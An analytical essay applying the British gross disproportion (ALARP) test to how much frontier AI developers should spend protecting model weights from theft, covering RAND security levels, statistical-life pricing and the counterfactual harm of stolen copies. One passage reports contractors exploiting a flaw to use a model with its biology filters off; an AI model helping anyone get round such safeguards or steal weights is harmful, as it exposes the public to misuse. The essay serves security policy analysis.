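# Putting a money value on the harm averted by preventing theft of frontier AI model weights

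## The gross disproportion test and what it asks of the benefit side

Under the gross disproportion test, a rule of British health and safety law, an organisation that creates a risk must take every practicable measure to reduce it, unless the measure would cost grossly more than the harm it averts is worth. Inspectors and engineers use the test for mines, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, where the harm is mostly deaths and injuries, which official lists value in money.

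The same reasoning could apply to companies that build frontier AI models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. If an attacker copies such a model, people outside the company may be harmed by crimes committed with the copy or by a shift in power between rival states. The company can make theft less likely by spending more on security. To use the test to decide how much more it should spend, someone has to put a money value on the harm the theft would do. The benefit side of the calculation is that value multiplied by the reduction in the probability of theft.

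### What a thief gets, and how well developers guard it

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They encode what the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The American research institute RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both far behind today's models. Using a stolen copy is cheap by comparison. The thief needs the model's architecture, the fixed structure the numbers fit into, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights. Beyond that, the thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

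A developer that keeps its weights to itself and lets customers use the model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to its models, and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the weights. If the contractors had copied them, Anthropic could not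 have stopped them from using the model.

Model weights have leaked before. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. But as of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed case of an outside attacker stealing a frontier model's weights, and the Mythos Preview incident did not provide one. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since copying leaves the original in place and a thief has good reason to stay quiet. The lack of a known case still makes the harm harder to value, because an analyst has no earlier thefts to look up, whereas an engineer valuing a plant explosion can look up earlier explosions.

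RAND also devised the scale that the field now uses to grade the protection of weights. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the strongest kind of attacker the protection can withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, SL1 keeps out amateurs, SL3 keeps out cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a nation-state has made its priority target. SL2 falls between the amateurs and the syndicates, and SL4 is the first level meant for attackers with a government behind them. The grading depends heavily on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who sometimes disagreed significantly, and its feasibility scores for each kind of attack are rounded averages of their opinions.

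On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that this means the two companies' safeguards may work against criminals but could fail against skilled hackers working for a foreign government. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

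Anthropic disputed this on the grounds that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's account. An outside review can misjudge a company by half a level, so the objection casts some doubt on the exact grade. It casts much less doubt on the conclusion about governments, which Anthropic had already conceded. In an August 2026 risk report, the company described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met the higher bar (Faisal, 2026). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the security measures in what it called its ASL-3 protections were already designed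 to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

Going higher would be costly. According to Mehta, Rosen's list of the measures needed includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing staff access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs should "be required to do a lot more". British courts and regulators developed the gross disproportion test for questions like how much more to require.

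### *Edwards* and the disproportion factor

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner could reasonably have been expected to secure the roof and walls of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the measure undone only if it shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

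Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), built its guidance on that judgment. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (the initials stand for "as low as reasonably practicable") distinguishes the test from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs. Under the HSE test, the organisation under the duty, which HSE calls the duty-holder, may have to pay for a measure even when the costs exceed the benefits, unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

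HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into arithmetic. Write $C$ for the cost of the measure, $B$ for the money value of the harm it averts, and $D$ for the disproportion factor, the number of times cost may exceed benefit before the duty-holder can refuse. The duty-holder may refuse only if

$$\frac{C}{B} > D.$$

With $D = 1$ this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Everything distinctive about the test comes from setting $D$ higher.

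The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate, and HSE has declined to write an algorithm for it, so it has to be judged case by case. HSE does report some rules of thumb that its inspectors use. Nuclear inspectors start from the factors that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Inspectors of major industrial hazards use similar numbers. HSE also thinks the factor should reflect how many people could die at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

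On that reasoning, a theft that might lead to mass casualties belongs near the top of the range. But raising the factor from 2 to 10 increases the justified spending only fivefold, and people can disagree by much more than that about how much harm the theft of a frontier model would do. Most of the argument in a weight-security case will therefore be about $B$.

HSE limits how duty-holders can use cost-benefit analysis, and several of the limits bear on AI developers. A duty-holder cannot reject a measure on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to excuse a breach of a statutory duty, justify an intolerable risk or defend evidently poor engineering. It also cannot use one to argue against relevant good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, unless the alternative is at least as effective. HSE disregards whether the duty-holder can afford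 the measure, so a small laboratory and a rich one face the same test.

Where a technology is too new for recognised good practice to exist, HSE expects duty-holders to follow whatever practice does fit and then compare risk and sacrifice from first principles. Frontier AI looks like such a case. RAND's security levels are a natural candidate for good practice, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls the security systems recommended for each level "preliminary" benchmarks. HSE also warns that even a universal practice may fall short of what is reasonably practicable, which weakens the defence that no competitor is at SL4. It adds that a high standard does not become binding on everyone just because a few firms have adopted it.

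HSE confines the assessment to the risks that the relevant legislation covers. For the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, those are risks to health, safety and welfare, and the regulations on major accident hazards add risks to the environment. Deaths that a thief causes with a stolen model might count as risks to health and safety, since the guidance includes members of the public and covers reasonably foreseeable harm that the duty-holder can control. Losing a lead to a rival country is not a risk of any of these kinds, so an analyst who includes it is applying the British test to a wider set of harms than HSE does.

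### HSE's chemical plant

HSE works through the example of a chemical plant with a process that could explode. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE then works out how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

Each line of the calculation multiplies a number of casualties by a price per casualty, the yearly chance of the explosion and the years of operation. The prices date from 2003 and include lost output, medical costs and the human cost. Officials derive the human cost from what people would pay for small reductions in risk.

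| Outcome | People | Price per case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The total, roughly £9,300, looks small for an accident that kills 20 people because the accident is so unlikely. The explosion would do about £37 million of harm at these prices, but the chance that it happens at any point in the plant's life is only about 1 in 4,000, so HSE divides the £37 million by 4,000. It then multiplies the result by a disproportion factor of 10, chosen because the consequences are grave, and remarks that a higher factor is unlikely. HSE concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. A company using a smaller factor would have to justify it.

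This is a coarse screening method, as HSE acknowledges. It leaves out inflation and discounting, which means giving less weight to money that comes later. HSE allows future safety benefits to be discounted at up to 1.5% a year (the 2003 figure), which would reduce the £9,283 to about £7,700. Uncertainty in the inputs makes a bigger difference, since HSE notes that some may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the analyst has already used the extreme values, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure. At the chemical plant, a quotation of £150,000 would therefore not be enough to justify the company's refusal, but one above £280,000 would.

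Applying the formula can also show that an intuitive judgment is wrong. To illustrate the test for new staff, HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE gives no probability for that explosion. If it were as likely as the one at the chemical plant, the benefit of preventing it would be about £50,000 over 25 years. The £1 million cost is 20 times that, which fails the test even with a factor of 10. The spending is obviously proportionate only if the explosion is much more likely than the one at the plant.

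HSE can complete its calculation because every item in it is a death or an injury, and each of these has a listed monetary value. An engineer supplies the probability of the explosion and the number of casualties, and the values come from the official list. Two people who disagree about the result can then find the item on which they differ.

### Weight theft in the same formula

Written out in symbols, the chemical plant's benefit is

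$$B = T \times p \times \sum_i n_i v_i,$$

where $T$ is the number of years, $p$ the yearly chance of the explosion, $n_i$ the number of people who suffer outcome $i$ and $v_i$ the price of that outcome. A security measure rarely removes the risk of theft completely, so for model weights the single chance $p$ gives way to a difference between two:

$$B = T \times (p_0 - p_1) \times H.$$

Here $p_0$ is the yearly chance of theft under present security, $p_1$ is the yearly chance with the new measure in place, $T$ is the number of years for which the weights are worth stealing, and $H$ is the expected harm, in money, from one successful theft.

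Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in any year, better controls would cut that to 1%, and the model will be worth stealing for two years. The controls then avert 0.08 of a theft on average, so $B = 0.08 \times H$. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to accept any cost up to $0.8 \times H$. At this step, the chemical plant calculation multiplied by £37 million, but there is no such figure for $H$. The chances of theft are hard to estimate too, but security specialists have at least begun to do so. The RAND report lists 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker, while $H$ has no equivalent estimates.

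Some parts of $H$ resemble the harms HSE values more than others do. If a thief used a stolen model to help carry out an attack that killed people, each death would have the same price as a death at the plant, but we would still need to know the number of deaths. An engineer can calculate an explosion's toll from the size of the blast and the number of people nearby. The toll of a theft depends on who holds the copy, what they want to do with it, and what they could have done without it.

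Other parts of the harm have neither a count nor a price. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and worsen the race between AI developers. HSE's list of benefits extends beyond casualties to environmental damage, the deployment of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination, but nothing on it resembles a year of lost advantage, and it is unclear what unit would measure one. Exposed secrets are similarly hard to value. In the same week as the report on the two companies' security, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal points out that an adversary who obtained those discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory unlock large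 amounts of sensitive Western data. Pricing that harm would require knowing which data would be exposed and how soon the adversary's own researchers would have made the same discoveries.

The easiest loss to put a figure on is the developer's own, meaning the money it spent on training and the business that a rival with a copy might take, but HSE's rules exclude this from $B$. If a measure spares the duty-holder damage, the duty-holder generally counts that as a saving and subtracts it from the measure's cost. If a £100 million security programme would spare a developer an expected £30 million of such damage, the developer enters a cost of £70 million, and the disproportion factor does not multiply the £30 million. HSE does not require a duty-holder to consider reputation, share price or market share at all, although it grants that they often influence real decisions. Figures for the developer's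 own losses therefore do not fill the gap in $H$, which consists of harm to other people.

An analyst can try to estimate $H$ one component at a time, starting with deaths, for which a price at least exists. Alternatively, the analyst can use the cost of the measure to calculate the smallest value of $H$ that would still oblige the developer to pay for it.

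## How a life is priced, and why stolen weights have no such price

HSE could price the 20 deaths at its chemical plant because economists had already estimated what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. Americans call the result the value of a statistical life, and British officials call it the value of preventing a fatality. Because of how economists derive this price, it can be applied to only some of the harm from a weight theft.

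### Small payments that add up to one death

Suppose that 100,000 people each run a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year, and that each would pay $100 to be rid of it. Left alone, the hazard would kill one of them on average. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. In symbols, if a person would pay $w$ to reduce the chance of dying by $\Delta p$, the value is

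$$\frac{w}{\Delta p} = \frac{\$100}{1/100{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}.$$

The figure in the example is the value of a small change in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for appraising public spending, defines it this way and says it is not meant for emergencies or rescues.

To find $w$, economists use wage studies and surveys. A wage study compares jobs that are alike except in their risk of death. If workers who face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year earn $1,000 more than similar workers in safer jobs, the implied value is again $10 million. This assumes that the jobs are otherwise alike and that the workers know the risks. Surveys can cover hazards that no employer pays people to face. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe an improvement in safety and ask people how much they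 would pay for it, although nobody actually pays.

American agencies rely mainly on wage studies to value a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department has used the same method since 2013, so the increase comes from inflation and higher real incomes.

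The Green Book gives no figure of its own and refers officials to the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), a spreadsheet of appraisal values last updated in November 2026. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 in human cost and £570,000 in financial costs such as lost production. At that price the 20 deaths at the chemical plant would count for £45 million, compared with £27 million on the 2003 list. UKOPA, the British pipeline operators' association, recommends about £2.5 million in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) and tells its members to treat that as a minimum. For harm short of death, the Treasury values a year of life in full health, known as a quality-adjusted life year. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore gave that value as £70,000 in 2020–21 prices in *Cost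 Benefit Analysis* (2025), a written parliamentary answer.

These figures are less reliable than they look. In 2012 prices, the UK government valued a road death at £1,117,101 in human costs, £585,716 in lost output and £1,006 in medical and ambulance costs, so about two-thirds of the total depended on what people had told researchers they would pay. According to TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, the human-cost part is based on a 1999 study by Carthy and colleagues. Thomas and Waddington, in *What is the value of life?*, argue that the British figure (£1.8 million in 2016 prices) has no evidential basis because it comes from a statistical analysis of sparse survey data. The American figure is also more than four times the British one at recent exchange rates, so an analyst who used it would put a much higher value on the same deaths from a weight theft.

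A fourfold difference in the price put on a death matters when a decision is close, but the people who disagree about the price still agree on what they are pricing.

### What the method depends on

The method needs a standard unit of harm. An analyst can add up deaths because, for this purpose, one death is much like another. HSE doubles the price for a death from cancer, but the unit is still one death.

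This way of pricing a life also works only for small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death does not have $10 million to pay to escape certain death, and the calculation becomes unreliable at risks well below certainty. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* applies a value of $10 million per life to a 1% risk of dying and arrives at $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. The paper uses this figure to argue that heavy spending on AI risk could be worthwhile, but its size is also a reason not to scale the price up to mass death without further argument.

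To price a life, researchers must observe people trading money against the risk of death, or at least describe a trade that people recognise. Workers choose between safer and better-paid jobs, and drivers decide whether to pay extra for a safer car. Both have some experience of what they are giving up.

Finally, the people whose choices set the price should be the people at risk. According to HM Treasury, the British values are averages from representative samples of the population, so they roughly reflect the preferences of the people a safer British road would protect. Someone else may pay for the safety measure, as the company does at the chemical plant, but the price is still based on what people like the potential victims would pay for their own safety.

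### Misuse, proliferation and a faster race

Stolen weights can do harm through misuse, when someone uses them to commit crimes, and through proliferation, when they are passed on to others. Theft can also speed up the race between developers or states, because a thief that has caught up puts pressure on the leader to move faster.

| Condition | Misuse | Proliferation | Faster race |
|---|---|---|---|
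| Standard unit of harm | Met: deaths, injuries, money lost | Fails: an extra copy is not itself a harm | Fails: a month of lead has no agreed worth |
| Small risk to each person | Met for ordinary crime, fails for mass death | Unknown | Unknown |
| Observable trade-offs | Only by borrowing from other risks | Fails | Fails |
| Price set by the people at risk | Partly met | Fails | Fails |

Of the harms that could follow from stolen weights, misuse comes closest to having an official price. Its victims lose money, get hurt or die, and officials have published prices for all of these. The Home Office, for example, publishes the social cost of different criminal offences for use in British appraisals. An analyst can therefore price misuse indirectly, by estimating the number of victims and looking up the price of each harm they suffered.

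The borrowed price is an imperfect fit. Nobody has bought protection against the misuse of a stolen model, so the analyst must assume that people would pay as much to avoid dying in an AI-assisted attack as in a car crash. HSE doubles its value for cancer deaths, which suggests that they might not. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Topic Note 3* (2026) points out that many of the available safety values come from Britain and other high-income countries, but the victims could live anywhere.

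Proliferation is hard to price because it has no good unit of measurement. An analyst could count copies or holders, but ten copies on idle servers do less harm than one copy held by a competent criminal group. Wider spread matters because it makes misuse more likely, but if an estimate of misuse already allows for later holders, adding a separate sum for proliferation would count their victims twice. The remaining harm mostly concerns power, since a government that obtains a copy may become more dangerous to its rivals without committing any crime that has a listed price.

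If a theft speeds up the race, we can at least try to measure the effect in months of lead lost, but a month has no fixed value. It could matter enormously if the leader would have used it to fix a dangerous fault in the next model, and hardly at all if the leader would have wasted it. People agree that deaths are harmful, but they disagree about whether a faster race is. Citizens of the country that catches up may welcome it, and faster development may bring both useful medicines and accidents sooner.

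No one buys a month of national lead in AI for themselves. Governments spend heavily on staying ahead, but they buy many things at once, so their defence budgets can't be used to work out what one month is worth. HM Treasury concedes that the contribution of defence "cannot easily be measured in monetary terms". A faster race would also affect foreigners and people not yet born, whom a national survey does not reach.

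The small-risk condition is less clear-cut than the others. If a theft raised each person's chance of dying in a later AI disaster by one in a million, the change would be small enough for the ordinary method, at least from each person's point of view. But nobody knows whether the change is one in a million, one in a thousand or zero.

An analyst could still try to estimate the deaths caused by a faster race: the theft shortens the lead, the leader cuts back on testing, a faulty model gets released, and people die. Each step needs its own probability, and there is no record of earlier cases from which to estimate it. In *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1*, Little and MacLennan (2026) warn that money values can mislead when evidence is thin and causal pathways are long. They cite a framework under which cost-benefit analysis in money is appropriate only if, among other things, analysts can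 credibly quantify and value the outcomes. The harm from misuse might meet that standard with effort, but the harm from losing a lead does not, because there is no agreed endpoint at which to count it.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards, calculates the disproportion factor by dividing the cost of preventing one fatality by the value of preventing one. If a control costs £50 million and prevents two expected deaths, each death costs £25 million to prevent, about 11 times HSE's current value. If the control's only effect is to preserve a lead, the number of deaths prevented is zero or unknown, so the factor cannot be calculated.

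### Environmental damage under the same test

Pollution is the closest precedent within the gross disproportion test. HSE counts avoided environmental damage as a benefit of a measure, but its cash values cover only deaths, injuries and illness. In its note to major-hazard inspectors, HSE says it is "only concerned with the risks to people", though it reminds them that measures to protect people may conflict with the need to protect the environment.

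Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, environmental regulators such as the Environment Agency oversee the risk of environmental harm. Guidance from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, a group of regulators and trade associations, has operators start by grading the damage from each possible accident instead of pricing it. The grade depends on how badly the accident would harm, say, a river or a protected habitat, and how long recovery would take. For each grade, the guidance sets one frequency above which the risk is intolerable and a lower one below which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator still has to show that further measures would be grossly disproportionate.

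A regulator could grade weight thefts in a similar way, by how much they would shorten a lead and how many others could obtain the copy. With invented numbers, it might tolerate one theft in 20 years that shortens the lead by a month, but only one in 1,000 years that shortens it by a year. A developer could then check its estimated chance of theft against the limit without anyone having to put a price on a month of lead.

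This would be a real gain, but it would not settle how much to spend. Ecologists can study rivers after spills to see how long the fish take to return, but nobody has comparable records of lost leads, so the limits would be political choices, though perhaps reasonable ones. Between those limits, the regulator would still have to compare a cost in pounds with a harm measured in months.

British officials price greenhouse gas emissions at what it costs to cut them enough to meet the country's legal targets, so they do not have to add up the damage from each tonne. If Parliament set a target for the security of model weights, economists could try to derive a price in the same way, but it would be much less informative. Emissions come from every part of the economy, so a price based on the national target can serve as an independent check on a single project. Only a few companies build frontier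 models, so the cost of meeting a security target would largely be the cost of the controls that the test is supposed to judge, making the calculation nearly circular.

HSE inspectors invoke the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure confidently. A plausible account of how the harm would come about can count as good reason. UKOPA gives pipeline operators much the same instruction. Under this rule, an AI developer could not refuse a sensible control just because $H$ has no price. The developer would not have to accept every control at any cost, since HSE asks for measures that are "prima-facie reasonable", and an inspector would still have to judge which ones are.

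### Asking the public or asking experts

Another way to get a missing price is to ask people for it. A survey could describe a programme that cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 1%, explain what a theft might lead to, and ask households how much extra tax they would pay for it. Multiplying the average answer by the number of households would give a single sum that covers misuse, proliferation and the race.

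Recent surveys on AI risk have measured attitudes rather than willingness to pay. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to rate AI from 1, always an opportunity for human society, to 7, always a risk. They also rated, on similar scales, how predictable its consequences are and whether it requires regulation. Someone who answers 6 on the first scale is more worried than someone who answers 3, but the answers do not show whether either would pay £5 or £500 to reduce the risk.

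*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the 89 participants whose before and after answers could be matched, 93% agreed before the event and 96% agreed after it. In a July 2023 national poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same wording, as did about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a representative sample, and they can call reducing that risk a priority without paying anything towards it.

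Asking people what they would pay would have its own problems, the best known of which is insensitivity to scale. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If households would likewise pay $50 for a security programme whether it prevented one theft or ten, the value per theft would be either $50 or $5 per household, depending on which question the researcher asked. Researchers can test for this by describing programmes of different sizes to different groups, and they should distrust the results if the answers barely change.

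Most people have some sense of what a safer road is worth to them, but few have thought about the theft of model weights, so they would have to form a view while answering the question. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) notes that people tend to be more concerned about risks that are new to them or that they do not understand. A high figure might therefore partly reflect how unfamiliar the risk is, and it could fall as people got used to AI. It could also rise quickly. At the Harvard event, the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85% between the two surveys. A price that changed so easily would be a poor basis for deciding what a company must spend.

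Economists can avoid surveys by calculating what a person with assumed preferences ought to pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for a hypothetical planner acting for all of society, and finds that the planner would give up 70% or more of a year's consumption to cut a 10% risk of immediate extinction to zero. That result is for one value of one parameter in the planner's preferences, and at higher values the planner would give up almost everything or prefer not to build the AI at all. The answer therefore depends mostly on the assumptions, which a developer who disliked the figure could reasonably dispute. The calculation also prices extinction, so someone would still have to estimate how much a single theft adds to the risk of extinction.

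Expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for numerical estimates and combine the answers, is better suited to questions such as how many months a thief would gain, or how many more attacks a stolen copy would make possible. These are the counts, $n_i$, and the probabilities in the formula for the chemical plant. Even on these questions we should expect wide disagreement, since RAND's specialists sometimes differed significantly on how feasible an attack was, which is much closer to their daily work. A security engineer may know better than most people how long a lead would last after a theft, but has no special knowledge of the prices, $v_i$, such as what the public should pay to keep that lead.

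## Estimating what a theft changes, and for how long

A security control can avert only the harm that a theft would add, so the gross disproportion test requires an estimate of that added harm. To make it, the analyst has to compare a world in which a thief takes the weights with the counterfactual, in which nobody does. A specialist who is asked how much harm a thief could do with a frontier model may instead add up all the harm AI could help someone do, which would give too large a figure.

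Write $H_1$ for the expected harm if a thief takes the weights, and $H_0$ for the expected harm over the same period if nobody does. The harm per theft, $H$, is the difference between them, and the benefit of a control in one year is

$$B_{\text{year}} = (p_0 - p_1) \times (H_1 - H_0).$$

HSE did not need an $H_0$ for its chemical plant, because without an explosion there are no casualties. For model weights, $H_0$ may be large, since criminals and governments already have other AI models. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted fraud would cost its victims £1 billion without the theft and £1.05 billion with it. The theft then adds £50 million. A control that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1% is worth 4% of that, or £2 million a year. An analyst who used the whole £1.05 billion would get £42 million.

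Counting only the crimes committed with the stolen copy would still overstate the harm, because some of the criminals would have committed the same crimes with another model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, includes an example from October 2026 in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings. Researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A thief who used a stolen model for the same job would add little harm, except perhaps by doing it faster.

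A thief stopped by a control might also steal an equally capable model from a competitor, in which case the control would avert almost no harm. But every developer could use this argument to lower its own estimate of the control's benefit, and then none of them would have to protect its weights. A regulator can avoid this by assessing the control as if all the leading developers adopted it, and estimating how much that would reduce the chance of the thief getting any of their models.

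### Where the copy goes

After a theft, the copy can go four main ways.

| What happens to the copy | Main harm | What the holder would otherwise use |
|---|---|---|
| A state keeps it secret | Espionage and cyberattacks; a lead that shrinks without the leader knowing | The best model its own developers have |
| A state uses it openly | A shorter lead, and pressure on the leader to move faster | The best model its own developers have |
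| Criminals use or sell it | Misuse, such as fraud and extortion | An open-weight model, or a closed one whose filters they can get round |
| It becomes public | Misuse by anyone; the lead over every rival shrinks at once | An open-weight model |

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, while a closed model is available only through its developer's own service. If $q_i$ is the probability of branch $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the harm added in that branch, then

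$$H_1 - H_0 = \sum_i q_i \, \Delta_i.$$

A government that keeps its stolen copy secret puts less pressure on the leading developer to speed up, because the developer does not know about the theft. The developer might also take more time over safety testing because it overestimates its lead. Open use of the copy corrects that mistake and increases the pressure to speed up.

Publication is the only branch that nobody can reverse. Anthropic could still withdraw two of its models in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required a licence to export them to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

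The probabilities also change after the theft, because copies spread. Suppose the initial chances are 60% for secret state use, 10% for open state use, 25% for criminal use and 5% for publication. If one in ten state copies and four in ten criminal copies later become public, the chance of eventual publication rises from 5% to 22%. Suppose also that publication would add £500 million of harm and each of the other outcomes £100 million. Without spread, the expected harm is £120 million. With it, the expected harm is £188 million if the copies leak at once, and about £154 million if they leak halfway through their useful life.

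Proliferation needs no separate monetary value when it is counted this way. An analyst should not assume that theft by a government is harmless to ordinary people just because governments rarely commit fraud, since the government's copy can leak.

### How long the copy stays useful

The useful life of a stolen copy ends when the thief could have had an equally capable model without the theft. From then on the copy adds no new harm, although earlier damage may last, since the thief keeps any secrets already copied. The time lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a natural first estimate of this period, and several groups have measured it.

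*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. On short tasks, the best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, from October 2026, placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

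Estimates for general ability vary more. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Around the same time, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, but only four to six months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. The tasks a thief would want the model for are not on any public test, so I expect the longer figures to be closer to the gap that matters here.

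For a theft by the Chinese government, the more relevant gap is between American and Chinese developers. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Measuring the gap between closed and open-weight models in months can mislead when progress comes in jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the UK's AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its measured gap does not predict when open-weight models will match them. In July AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models.

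Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the useful life of stolen weights for late 2026, with four months as the low case and 14 as the high case. Assuming a life of much more than a year would need a specific reason, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

The total harm depends on the useful life, $L$, and on how the monthly harm changes during it. If a stolen copy adds harm at a constant rate $h$, the total is $hL$. If the rate starts at $h$ and falls steadily to zero, the total is half as much:

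$$\int_0^L h\left(1 - \frac{t}{L}\right)dt = \frac{hL}{2}.$$

With an invented rate of £10 million a month, the totals are:

| Useful life | Constant rate | Rate fading to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | £40 million | £20 million |
| 7 months | £70 million | £35 million |
| 14 months | £140 million | £70 million |

The control that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1% has a benefit of between £0.8 million and £5.6 million a year, even with the same value of $h$.

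A constant rate suits an ability that a model either has or lacks. If only the stolen model can guide someone through a particular kind of attack, its advantage lasts until an open-weight model can do the same. A declining rate is more realistic for ordinary hacking, where alternatives improve month by month and defenders repair the flaws that attackers have been using. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers have anything as good. A theft takes that time away, so the harm is likely to be greatest soon after the theft.

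The table uses the same $h$ for every $L$, which may understate the difference between the rows. A model 14 months ahead of the alternatives is probably more dangerous at first than one four months ahead. If the starting rate of harm is proportional to the gap, total harm grows with the square of $L$, and the longest case causes about 12 times as much harm as the shortest, instead of 3.5 times.

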